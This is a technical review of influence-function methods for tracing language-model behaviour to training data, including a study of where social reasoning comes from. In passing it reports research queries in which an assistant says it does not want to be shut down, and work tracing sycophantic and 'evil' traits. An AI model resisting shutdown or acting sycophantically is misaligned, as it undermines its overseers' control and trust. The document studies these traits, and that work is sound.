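The derivation requires that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards from there in every direction. The small example satisfies both conditions, but neural networks usually don't. Developers stop training before the parameters settle. Networks also have flat directions, in which changing the parameters doesn't change the loss, so the formula would divide by zero. In other directions the curvature can be negative, and then the formula moves the parameters the wrong way. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the formula is undefined under these conditions.

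To avoid negative curvature, researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the model's outputs as changing linearly with the parameters. To limit the effect of nearly flat directions, they also usually add a small constant, the damping term, to the curvature in every direction. In a direction with curvature 0.001, for example, the inverse curvature multiplies the gradient by 1,000 without damping, but by only about 10 with a damping term of 0.1.

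These repairs change what the formula estimates. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the repaired formula describes a small adjustment to the finished model. The adjustment changes the loss on z, with penalties for moving far from the current parameters and for changing the model's outputs on the rest of the data. The result is called the proximal Bregman response function, and the repaired formula exactly matches a linearised version of it.

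Influence functions estimate a document's effect by adjusting the finished model, which can give a different result from training the model again. Measuring the difference requires retraining. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss some of what happens during training, such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together). This could matter for social reasoning, because documents that helped the ability form may have little effect on the model once it has that ability.

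### Making the calculation feasible

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 49 quintillion entries, far too many to compute or store. The approach that needs the least compute leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients, multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Sindlinger and colleagues test a version of this approach called GradSim.

Leaving out the curvature can reverse the ranking of two documents. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 100 and 1, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Document A has the gradient (10, 0) and document B has (0, 1). The dot products are 10 and 1, so A seems far more important. Dividing by the curvature gives 10/100 = 0.1 for A and 1/1 = 1 for B, so B ranks higher, because A's large gradient lies in a direction where the parameters can barely move.

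TrackStar includes a rough correction for curvature and works on a whole pretraining corpus. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a model with 8 billion parameters and its 160 billion tokens of training text. The method first divides each entry of a document's gradient by its typical size, so that a few parameters with usually large gradients don't dominate. It then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers, each a random weighted sum of the original entries. Dot products stay roughly the same after this compression, so researchers can store one short list per document and reuse it for every query.

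The next step applies a matrix that stands in for the Hessian and records which parts of the compressed gradients tend to be large together. Chang and colleagues estimate this matrix partly from the queries, which reduces the weight of anything the queries share, such as a question template. This should help with Trott and colleagues' belief passages, whose versions share most of their wording. But when every query tests the same skill, the features they share may include the skill itself, which would then also get less weight.

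Finally, TrackStar scales every gradient to the same length, which prevents documents with unusually large gradients from ranking first for every query. The resulting score runs from −1 to 1 and is useful for ranking, but it no longer estimates how much the loss would change. Scaling can also favour very short texts. When Sindlinger and colleagues traced facts using scaled gradients, 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the scaling.

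Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) approximates the curvature more accurately. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer gets its own table. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the product of a signal entering the layer and an error signal coming back from its output. K-FAC treats these signals as statistically independent, so two small tables, one for each kind of signal, can replace the layer's large one. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the large table would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two small ones have a total of about 34 million. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC identifies but measures the curvature along each one directly, which takes another pass over the data. Sindlinger and colleagues found that this extra step made little difference.

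Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the layers that process each token separately. They treated the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, as fixed. Tracking which character saw an object move probably depends on attention, so this simplification may leave out much of what matters for belief reasoning.

Even with an easily computed substitute for the Hessian, researchers need a gradient for every document they want to score, which for a whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues reduced the compute per query by scoring many queries in a single pass over a sample of the data. They also tried scoring only the 10,000 passages whose words best matched the query. This is faster but excludes documents that express a similar idea in different words, which are probably the most interesting ones for studying a social skill.

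### Sampling nearby models and following the training run

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian. They take many noisy training steps from the finished model, while pulling the parameters back towards their original values, and record the losses on the training document and the query along the way. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the document counts as helpful for the query. In the worked example, moving θ slightly above 4 raises the losses on 1 and on the query but lowers the loss on 10, so 1 is helpful and 10 is harmful. The Bayesian influence is minus the covariance of the two losses, so a negative value here means the document helped.

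For well-behaved models, the main term of the Bayesian influence measure is the classical formula. The Bayesian measure works with any type of layer, including attention, and is efficient for a small number of queries or for tracing influence between individual tokens. EK-FAC is more efficient when many queries share its set-up computation. The Bayesian scores depend on how far the sampled models are from the original, and there is no well-founded rule for choosing that distance.

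Trajectory methods instead track how a document's effect changes over the training run. Leaving a document out of one training step changes the parameters slightly, and each later step shrinks, enlarges or preserves that difference. With a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each step multiplies the difference by 0.9, so only 12% of it remains after 20 steps. In a flat direction, where the curvature is 0, all of it remains. These methods don't assume that training has converged. Sindlinger and colleagues note that two of them, SOURCE and MAGIC, could match the leave-one-out effect more closely but are hard to use with many queries.

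Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that a large part of the error came from assuming the wrong training algorithm. The usual formulas assume a simple one, but developers mostly use AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Correcting this mismatch improved the estimates in all four settings tested, the largest being a model with a billion parameters. The remaining errors from the straight-line approximation accumulate from step to step, so estimates are least reliable for documents from early in training.

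### Choosing the observable for a social skill

The simplest observable is the loss on one answer, but a document can score highly by matching the answer's topic, format or vocabulary instead of the skill the answer displays. In one of Grosse and colleagues' queries, a user asks an assistant whether its "helpfulness module" and "harmlessness module" should make a deal to take turns getting their way, and the assistant refuses. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passage was about parody and misinformation, but it shared the phrase "race to the bottom" with the answer. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage was about designing learning agents that avoid causing damage. This is much closer to the subject of the answer, but neither passage is about bargaining.

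A contrast between a good and a bad answer removes some of what is irrelevant. The score is:

influence on the good answer − influence on the bad answer

Sindlinger and colleagues use pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A document about boys or injuries should affect both sentences about equally, so most of its influence cancels out in the contrast between them. For facts and two of the four grammatical constructions they studied, the correct sentence alone produced much the same ranking as the contrast. The contrast was essential for the other two constructions, reflexives like "himself" and words like "anymore" that depend on a negative.

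The belief passages allow this kind of contrast because their two possible answers differ only in the location. Suppose an article about household storage raises the log probability of both "hall" and "study" by 0.03, so its contrast is zero. If a story about someone searching the wrong drawer raises the log probability of "hall" by 0.02 and lowers that of "study" by 0.01, its contrast is 0.03, although it has less influence on the correct answer than the article. In the unscaled formula, subtracting the two influences gives exactly the influence on the difference in log probability. This equality no longer holds when each gradient is scaled to the same length.

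Contrasts are harder to construct for persuasion and bargaining. A strong and a weak argument for the same claim usually differ in length and tone as well as persuasive technique. The best pairs would be edited versions of one argument, with evidence from real listeners that the edit changed how persuasive it was. For bargaining, two counter-offers could have the same wording and different terms, but which one is better depends on what the other party would accept.

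Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer's loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. They represent the concept as a direction in the activity of one layer. The direction can come from a probe, which is a simple detector for the concept, or from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into separate features. The observable is then:

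φ = v · a

Here a is the layer's activity on a test input and v is the direction. The rest of the influence formula stays the same.

In one test, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Standard influence functions traced the response to training examples about general subjects such as legal terms, tax relief and food. The concept-based version, which used a direction for "evil", traced it to examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

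Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mixtures of sound and flawed examples, such as good and bad medical advice. They then removed the examples with the highest scores and retrained the models. Removing examples chosen by the concept-based method reduced the "evil" trait more than removing those chosen by standard influence functions, and the results for sycophancy were broadly similar.

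On real assistant conversations, a much simpler method did best. It scores each example by how strongly the example activates the direction, without using gradients. In a timing test, it took 57 seconds per thousand examples, compared with about 20 minutes for the concept-based method. But it sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples had little obvious connection to the trait, such as mistakes in mathematics problems.

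A direction for a social skill would be harder to find than one for a propensity such as sycophancy. A direction that distinguishes persuasive text from neutral text might represent the attempt to persuade, regardless of its success. A researcher would need to compare successful and unsuccessful attempts, then check that strengthening the direction makes the model more persuasive. Otherwise the scores could identify documents that taught the model to argue more often rather than more persuasively.

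### What the first large studies found

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models. They studied four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and traced answers involving facts, mathematics, code and role-play to training documents. Many of the answers came from a larger assistant that had also been post-trained, so the results concern how a pretrained model could come to produce such answers, not why the assistant gave those answers rather than others.

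As models grew, the most influential training passages had a more abstract connection to the query. In one query, an assistant says it doesn't want to be shut down. For the smallest model, the top passages only shared wording with the answer, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a crew has to leave a lonely computer behind. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports that English passages also had more influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the query in the larger models. Grosse and colleagues concluded that role-play mostly imitates examples or descriptions of similar behaviour in the training data, and doesn't come from sophisticated planning. A model's social behaviour could have the same origin, but they did not test whether the role-play showed any social skill.

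Influence was also spread across many passages. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. Yet in the plotted scores for the largest model, which covered eight queries, no passage had an influence above 1. At an influence of 1, one extra copy of a passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. A full answer contains much more information than one such passage would add, so it must have drawn on many.

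*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared how pretraining documents influence answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical reasoning questions. The study used two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million documents for 40 questions of each type per model. When two reasoning questions needed the same procedure with different numbers, such as finding the slope of a line, the same documents tended to influence both. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such overlap.

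The influential documents for factual and reasoning questions also differed in content. In the smaller model, the answer appeared among the top 500 documents for 55% of factual questions and 7% of reasoning questions. In the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. For the slope questions, highly ranked documents often explained the method in equations or computer code.

Ruis and colleagues found that individual documents generally had less influence on reasoning than on facts, relative to the amount of information in the answer, and that their influence on reasoning varied less from question to question. This is usually summarized as reasoning drawing weakly on many documents and facts drawing strongly on a few. But in the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts, which doesn't fit that summary.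 Ruis and colleagues say this could be noise. They also acknowledge that their sample could have missed rare documents that matter a great deal for reasoning. They think this is unlikely, partly because the sample included documents with the answers to many individual reasoning steps, and those documents did not rank highly.

These results may not carry over to social reasoning, because few texts explain how to work out what someone believes the way a textbook can explain how to find a slope. If they do carry over, the same documents should score highly across false-belief stories with different characters and objects, and no single document should have much influence.

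## Influence scores for social reasoning

*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) computed influence scores for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to find out which kinds of text support social reasoning. Its main test was SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

### Scoring 576 kinds of text

Dolma 3, Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, has about 1.26 billion distinct documents. Classifiers assigned most of them one of 24 topics, such as Health or Social Life, and one of 24 formats, such as News Article or Tutorial. Each of the 576 combinations is a bin. The researchers drew 10,000 documents from each bin, except for 17 smaller bins, which they used in full. This gave them 5.68 million documents, less than half a percent of the corpus. The corpus's separate collections of code, mathematics and reference works weren't sorted into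 bins, so the researchers couldn't detect what those collections contributed.

The team scored the documents with TrackStar. For each benchmark, they averaged the gradients of the loss on the correct answers, and a document's score measures how closely its gradient lines up with that average. Unlike Grosse and colleagues, they included the attention layers. They averaged the scores within each bin and converted the averages to z-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below the mean of all 576 bins. A bin with a negative z-score helps less than the average bin but isn't necessarily harmful.

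They repeated this for four benchmarks, chosen to separate subject matter from reasoning:

| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA (10,000 questions) | MMLU Social Sciences (3,077) |
| Scientific | ARC-Challenge (1,172) | MMLU STEM (3,018) |

If SocialIQA drew on certain texts only because they are about people and society, MMLU Social Sciences should draw on them too.

Averaging over bins removes much of the random error in the scores of single documents. Suppose that documents of some kind have a true average score of 1, but individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 50. A single score is too noisy to be useful, but the average of 10,000 has a standard error of 50/√10,000 = 0.5. Bins also make benchmarks comparable, and a developer could add or remove a whole kind of text more easily than pick out single pages. However, averaging can't remove an error that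 shifts all the scores in a bin in the same direction, such as the bias of scaled gradients towards very short texts.

The study's use of two models could cause another systematic error. The study takes document gradients from the base model, before post-training, and query gradients from the instruction-tuned assistant, which follows the test prompts more reliably. Ruis and colleagues did the same. This approach assumes that a document affects the base model and the assistant's answers in the same way, although post-training may have changed which parameters those answers depend on. The method also assigns no influence to post-training data, so it would miss any social reasoning that the assistant learned from example responses.

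### How SocialIQA differs from the other benchmarks

Documentation, a format that covers technical writing and source code, scored highest for the three comparison benchmarks, with average z-scores between 2.0 and 2.4. For SocialIQA, the highest-scoring format was Customer Support at 1.07, followed by Documentation at 0.44 and FAQ pages at 0.35. The topics Literature and Social Life had positive averages for SocialIQA and negative averages for the other three benchmarks. The scores for MMLU Social Sciences were much like those for the two scientific benchmarks, so social subject matter alone doesn't explain SocialIQA's scores.

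Across all 576 bins, SocialIQA's scores correlate at only 0.06 to 0.22 with those of the other three benchmarks. Matlin and colleagues give the correlations among those three as 0.53 to 0.86 in one place and 0.76 to 0.86 in another, and do not reconcile the two ranges. Only the wider range fits a third figure in the paper, which puts the average correlation among the three 0.52 above SocialIQA's average correlation with them of 0.12. The three must therefore average about 0.64, which is below the narrower range. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the team's later interactive summary, uses the narrower range. SocialIQA is the outlier with either range, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

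Much of that gap comes from one bin, Literature × Customer Support. Its z-score was +16.0 for SocialIQA, and Matlin and colleagues found negative scores for the other three benchmarks. The squares of 576 z-scores add up to 576, and the square of 16 is 256, so this bin accounts for 44% of the variation in SocialIQA's profile. The last column of this table follows from the other two:

| Benchmark compared with SocialIQA | z-score of Literature × Customer Support | Correlation over all bins | Correlation without this bin |
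|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Social Sciences | −7.31 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.92 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| MMLU STEM | −5.75 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

Matlin and colleagues argue that no single bin accounts for the difference. SocialIQA is still the outlier without this bin, but a much less extreme one.

The Literature × Customer Support bin also matters for their second main conclusion, that social and scientific reasoning draw on more distinct kinds of text than social and scientific knowledge do. They base this partly on the largest difference between topic averages, which is 0.91 for the reasoning benchmarks (Literature) and 0.63 for the knowledge benchmarks (Software Development). The bin is one of 24 in the Literature average and contributes (16.0 + 1.92)/24 = 0.75 of the 0.91. The next-largest difference for the reasoning benchmarks is 0.67, for travel, which is hardly more than the 0.63 for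 the knowledge benchmarks.

### What the extreme bin contains

The bin with the highest score for SocialIQA consists of short question-and-answer texts, averaging 245 words, of the kind a book club might produce. Second-person pronouns are about three times as common in it as in the whole corpus. Terms for mental states are only slightly more common, at 6.2 per thousand words against 5.1. Question-and-answer forums about social life use such terms far more, at 15.6 per thousand words, but ranked only ninth.

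The bin's score may be so extreme partly because its documents resemble each other. When 10,000 documents are all different, their gradients point in many directions and mostly cancel out in the average. If the documents are nearly identical, little cancels, so the average can be far from zero, positive or negative, for almost any benchmark. This would fit the bin's large negative scores on the two MMLU benchmarks. Comparing the documents' gradients would test this explanation.

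The Allen Institute for AI's account of the study, *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026), describes the influential text as narrative and interpersonal. The evidence for "interpersonal" is better than the evidence for "narrative", and the study does not establish that models learn about people from fiction. Its topic Literature covers literary criticism, linguistics, philosophy and the humanities. Short stories and novel chapters belong to the format Creative Writing, which did not clearly separate SocialIQA from the other benchmarks. Half of SocialIQA's top 20 bins contain expository or structured text, such as manuals and tables, and industrial documentation ranked second.

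Ai2 also suggests that dialogue-rich writing may contribute to reasoning beyond social situations, because it was more influential on both reasoning benchmarks than on the knowledge benchmarks. The extreme bin provides little support for this idea. In that bin, dialogue-rich writing scored below average for ARC-Challenge, both on questions the model answered correctly (z = −0.8) and on those it got wrong (z = −6.8).

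### Influence per document and in total

The Literature × Customer Support bin has about 34,000 documents in the corpus, less than 0.01% of the tokens. The largest bin, academic writing on science and technology, has 44 million documents and 14% of the tokens. Giving both the same sample size lets researchers measure rare kinds of text that a proportional sample would barely include. The results then describe how much a typical document of each kind helps.

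The total contribution of a kind of text also depends on how much of it was in the training data. The academic bin has about 1,300 times as many documents as the literary one, so its total could be larger even if each document had a thousandth of the influence. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the bins by their actual size in tokens, the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA came from technical and tutorial text. A developer deciding what to add to a corpus needs the score per document. The total is more relevant to explaining where the existing model got its ability, although adding up scores ignores any overlap in what the model learns from different documents.

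### Beliefs, negotiation and other social tests

Matlin and colleagues computed influence scores for a wider set of social, moral and theory-of-mind tests, after first checking whether the model could do them. On ToMBench, a collection of theory-of-mind tasks, it got 64% right, against 33% for guessing. On NegotiationToM, which covers what negotiators want and believe, it got 43%, against 20%. On SimpleToM, it answered 69% of questions about characters' mental states correctly, but did no better than chance on questions about their behaviour or how to judge it. The researchers did not use the behaviour and judgement questions as evidence about where social reasoning comes from, because they could learn little about a skill from influence on answers that were no better than guesses.

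SocialIQA's profile does not seem typical of social reasoning, since most of the influential text for the other tests looks quite different. For NegotiationToM, 18 of the 20 highest-scoring bins contain expository or structured text, led by documentation about politics. Literature × Customer Support is not among the 20, although its score was positive for all six of the main additional tests. Across the social tests, documentation, legal notices, structured data and academic writing were the most consistently helpful kinds of text. Several of these bins also helped with the scientific benchmarks, so the researchers regard them as broadly useful rather than specifically social.

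The unusual profile may therefore reflect the kind of question in SocialIQA, which is mostly about what someone will feel or do after a small everyday event. SocialIQA is also multiple-choice, but the scores track the likelihood of the right answer without subtracting that of the wrong ones, so a document can get credit for helping the model understand the question. Comparing SocialIQA with other multiple-choice benchmarks removes some of this effect, but those benchmarks don't share its vocabulary of names, feelings and plans. NegotiationToM is the closest of these tests to bargaining, but it tests the model with questions about negotiators rather than by having it negotiate.

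### Unlearning as a causal check

Influence scores are predictions, so Matlin and colleagues tested them by unlearning, which is further training meant to undo the effect of chosen data. Normal training changes the parameters to make a document more likely. Unlearning changes them to make it less likely, while the model keeps training normally on other documents to preserve its general abilities. Each update combines two gradients:

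update gradient = (retain gradient / its length) − (forget gradient / its length)

The forget gradient comes from the chosen documents and the retain gradient from the others. Dividing each gradient by its length keeps either one from dominating their combination. A step against the combined gradient lowers the loss on the retained documents and raises it on the chosen ones. The step changes only a small set of parameters added to the attention layers.

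The process stops when the model predicts the chosen documents as badly as the original model predicted shuffled versions of them. It also stops after 5,000 steps, or if accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions falls below 90% of its starting level.

The researchers originally described unlearning 2,000 documents at a time, but their main comparison used smaller sets. In each of the 24 topics, they unlearned the 200 documents with the highest influence on a benchmark and, in separate runs, random documents from the same topic. With three random seeds, this gave 72 pairs of runs per benchmark. The paper describes the random sets as the same size as the selected ones, while HCAI-Lab gives 1,000 documents for each random set. If HCAI-Lab's figure is right, unlearning 200 selected documents hurt SocialIQA performance more than unlearning five times as many random ones.

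| Benchmark | Median extra loss of accuracy from forgetting influential documents (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The effect on SocialIQA is clear but small compared with the gap between the model's starting accuracy of 80.3% and the one-third expected from guessing. The three seeds repeat the same topics, so the 72 pairs are not fully independent, but the result is still statistically significant when the results for each topic are averaged. There is weak evidence of an effect on MMLU STEM and none of an effect on MMLU Social Sciences. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the influential documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones.

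This comparison tests how well the scores rank documents within a topic, not whether Literature matters more to SocialIQA than other topics do. In a separate series of runs, the researchers unlearned 2,000 documents from one topic at a time. Unlearning text about education and jobs lowered scores the most on average, including a drop of 2.7 points on SocialIQA. Unlearning documents drawn at random from the whole corpus lowered SocialIQA scores about as much as unlearning a typical topic, so the procedure itself probably causes much of the loss. For both MMLU benchmarks, the highest-scoring bin was industrial documentation, but industrial text was a poor target for unlearning. The ranking of bins therefore has much less support than the ranking of documents for SocialIQA.

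### Why retraining would be stronger evidence

A high influence score means that a document's gradient lines up with the benchmark's gradient, so a small unlearning step that raises the loss on the document will tend to raise the loss on the benchmark too. This would happen even if the model had never trained on the document. The successful unlearning test shows that the scores can predict how changes to the finished model affect its accuracy. That is useful, especially since the scores mostly failed to do this for the other three benchmarks, but it is not evidence that the model originally learned the skill from those documents.

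A model retrained without certain documents could still learn the skill from similar ones. Unlearning those documents changes parameters that the skill depends on, regardless of which documents taught it, so it can make replaceable documents look necessary.

Unlearning can also make important text look unimportant. Ai2 describes a study of an earlier model, Olmo-7B, in which facts that appeared more often in the training data were harder to erase. Social knowledge is probably very common in web text. If trying to unlearn some of it has little effect, the model may have learned it too thoroughly for the procedure to remove.

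Retraining is much more practical for fine-tuning data than for a pretraining corpus. Kowal and colleagues used retraining to check their scores for traits such as sycophancy.

### A larger effect that the scores did not predict

Matlin and colleagues had the model unlearn each topic in turn and tested it on three ToMBench tasks: understanding hints, recognising social blunders, and explaining why characters in strange stories say what they say. Unlearning the Social Life topic, which covers family, friends and relationships, had the largest effect in the study. It lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points more than a control run did (95% confidence interval 11 to 38). On the measure the researchers consider primary, the drop was 12 points. Unlearning text about science, mathematics and technology had almost no effect on these tasks.

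This is better evidence than the SocialIQA result that a recognisable kind of social text supports a social ability, but it is only one experiment, with three tasks and three seeds. The base model's scores on several ToMBench tasks were also already near the limit of what the test can measure. Forgetting Social Life had no detectable effect on simple false-belief questions. This may be because models answer such questions with mechanisms that also track outdated photographs, as Sahin and colleagues suggest, but the model could also have learned about false beliefs from many other topics.

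The result counts against the influence scores. Social Life had only a middling score for these tests, and across the 24 topics, influence had essentially no correlation with the damage from unlearning. Researchers who had used the scores to choose a topic to test would probably have chosen a different one.

Matlin and colleagues have since repeated the study on two other 7-billion-parameter models with public training data: Comma v0.1, trained on the Common Pile, and DCLM-Baseline. Forgetting selected documents again damaged the matching ability more than the controls did. However, the kinds of text that supported each ability differed between corpora, so the prominence of literary customer-support pages may be specific to Dolma 3.

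## Checking influence scores against retraining

An influence score is a prediction, and the most direct way to test it is to retrain the model on changed data. Unlike the unlearning check on SocialIQA, retraining shows whether a model can learn the skill without the documents in question. The most careful tests so far concern grammar and facts in small models.

### How the tests work

Researchers usually remove the highest-scoring documents, retrain the model, and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of documents at random. They need the random comparison because a model trained on less text tends to be slightly worse anyway. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a simple version using GPT-2. It removes between 50 and 300 high-scoring blocks of text, with five seeds for each removal, and compares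 the results with removing random blocks. It measures the damage on the same 50 passages used to choose the blocks. That is reasonable for testing predictions about those passages, but a test of a skill should measure the damage on new questions.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole ranking, whereas removing the top documents tests only one end of it. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record the observable. They then add up the influence scores of the documents in each subset to predict how the models will rank. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, so 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. *LoRIF* reports an LDS of 0.39 for the most accurate version of its method, based on 500 GPT2-small models, five trained on each of 100 random halves of a corpus.

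Retraining models with 7 and 70 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so the researchers instead gave each finished model one more training step on the top-ranked documents and measured how much more likely the answer became. On GPT2-small, methods with a higher LDS mostly did better on this test too. But like unlearning, it only measures how the finished model responds to a small change.

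### Noise from random seeds

Seed noise can easily hide the effect of a single document. Suppose that a test score has a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, and that one document raises the score by 0.01 points. The sample-size formula for persuasion studies, n ≈ 16/d², applies here too. Detecting the document's effect would take 160,000 training runs with it and 160,000 without it. If a group of documents raised the score by 1 point, detecting its effect would take only 16 runs with the group and 16 without it.

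*f-INE* (2025) reports that a model's loss on particular test examples varies considerably between runs. Data that looks unimportant in one run may therefore matter in the next. Averaging over many seeds solves this problem but can hide an example's effect on how much results vary between seeds. In a small regression task in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, removing one example changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from seed to seed.

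Seed noise also makes attribution methods look worse than they are. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* gives the size of this bias for an ordinary correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of training runs per subset, and λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. The median λ was 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2. With one run per subset, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.29 for the classifier and 0.51 for GPT-2. With five runs, it would appear as 0.46 and 0.58. Researchers can estimate λ from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. This cut the number of runs needed to match the standard five-run result by a factor of two to five. If λ was similar for the GPT2-small models in *LoRIF*, noise explains very little of the gap between the correlation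 of 0.39 and a perfect correlation of 1.

### Whether flagged sentences contain the property

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the sentences that taught a model something. They trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For four grammatical phenomena and for facts, they compared models trained on the full corpus with models trained on filtered versions. To filter out a fact, they removed sentences that mention both parts of it, such as Paris and France, and many that mention only one.

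They then kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since removing the sentences had apparently caused these errors. For each item, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the property. They compared the results with those of BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words.

| Property | Example of a contrast | Top-ten sentences with the property, best influence method | Keyword search |
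|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Question structure | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts | "Paris is in France" / "Paris is in Germany" | Up to 35% | Lower |

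Keyword search probably did so well on reflexives because the two sentences differ only in the reflexive, so it finds sentences with "himself". K-FAC was the best influence method for all four grammatical phenomena, and TrackStar was best for facts. GradSim, which ignores curvature, was consistently the weakest.

The filtering worked much better for some properties than for others. In the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, it reduced accuracy on words like "anymore" from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the sentences about facts reduced accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1%, even though the researchers tested only facts with enough support in the corpus. The full model knew only 52 facts that the filtered model didn't. Some answers improved. For example, a model could become more likely to choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic once Warsaw was gone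 from the training data.

Many of the flagged sentences without the property were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" links "boy" with a masculine pronoun, though it contains no reflexive. For facts in the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one part of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. A sentence about Paris that doesn't mention France could have been flagged in error, or it could have helped the model learn the fact. Counting properties can't distinguish the two. Sindlinger and colleagues also used only one seed, so some of the differences between the full and filtered models may be noise.

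### Removing the indirect evidence

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such indirectly relevant sentences matter. They trained 270 models of 67 million parameters each, removing different groups of sentences from a corpus of 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences.

They first trained five models on the full corpus and used EK-FAC to score every sentence for 15 grammatical phenomena. Their observable was based on the margin m, the log probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one:

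loss on a pair = −log(1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ))

This loss gives more weight to pairs that are difficult for the model. A pair's weight is 0.5 when m is 0 but only about 0.05 when m is 3, so the scores mostly reflect what would change the model's weaker preferences.

For each phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that did not contain it, about 2.5% of the corpus. In separate runs, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, or the 60,000 best matches from a keyword search. Every new model had the same starting parameters and data order as one of the original five, which reduced noise from random seeds. They measured accuracy on sentence pairs not used to calculate the scores.

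Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena and all five starting points. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for another phenomenon's evidence. Removing keyword matches lowered accuracy less than removing the influential sentences, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result.

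Five of the phenomena were common enough for Dai and colleagues to remove 60,000 sentences that directly contained them. Removing those sentences did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. If models learn social skills the same way, the text that contributes most to a model's ability to persuade may not look persuasive.

The study is the best evidence here that influence functions can find groups of documents with real retraining effects, but it doesn't show that the scores predict the size of those effects. The biggest losses tended to occur on phenomena that the models had barely learned. For one type of question, the original models got 31% right, which is worse than guessing. In such cases, removing sentences may only have changed the models' preferences about the test's artificial sentences. Dai and colleagues also did not check by hand how many direct examples their filters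 had missed.

### Fine-tuning data

Tests on fine-tuning data have given more negative results. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then checked whether the example ranked as most influential on a harmful answer was itself harmful. When half of the examples were harmful, influence methods were right between 83% and 95% of the time. When about 8% were harmful, this fell to between 0.1% and 21%. A simple comparison of the models' internal activity on the training example and the harmful answer was right at least 96% of the time in both cases.

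Li and colleagues assumed that the harmful examples were responsible without measuring the effect of each one, which is reasonable because fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left the models safe. They suggested three reasons for the failure. First, when damping is much larger than the curvature in most directions, the inverse curvature becomes nearly the same everywhere, so the method reduces to comparing gradients. Second, training had not clearly converged. Third, changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour. For example, harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved one model's parameters about equally far, but only harmful fine-tuning made it comply with most harmful requests.

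The third reason is the least convincing, because two changes of the same size can point in different directions, and influence functions account for direction.

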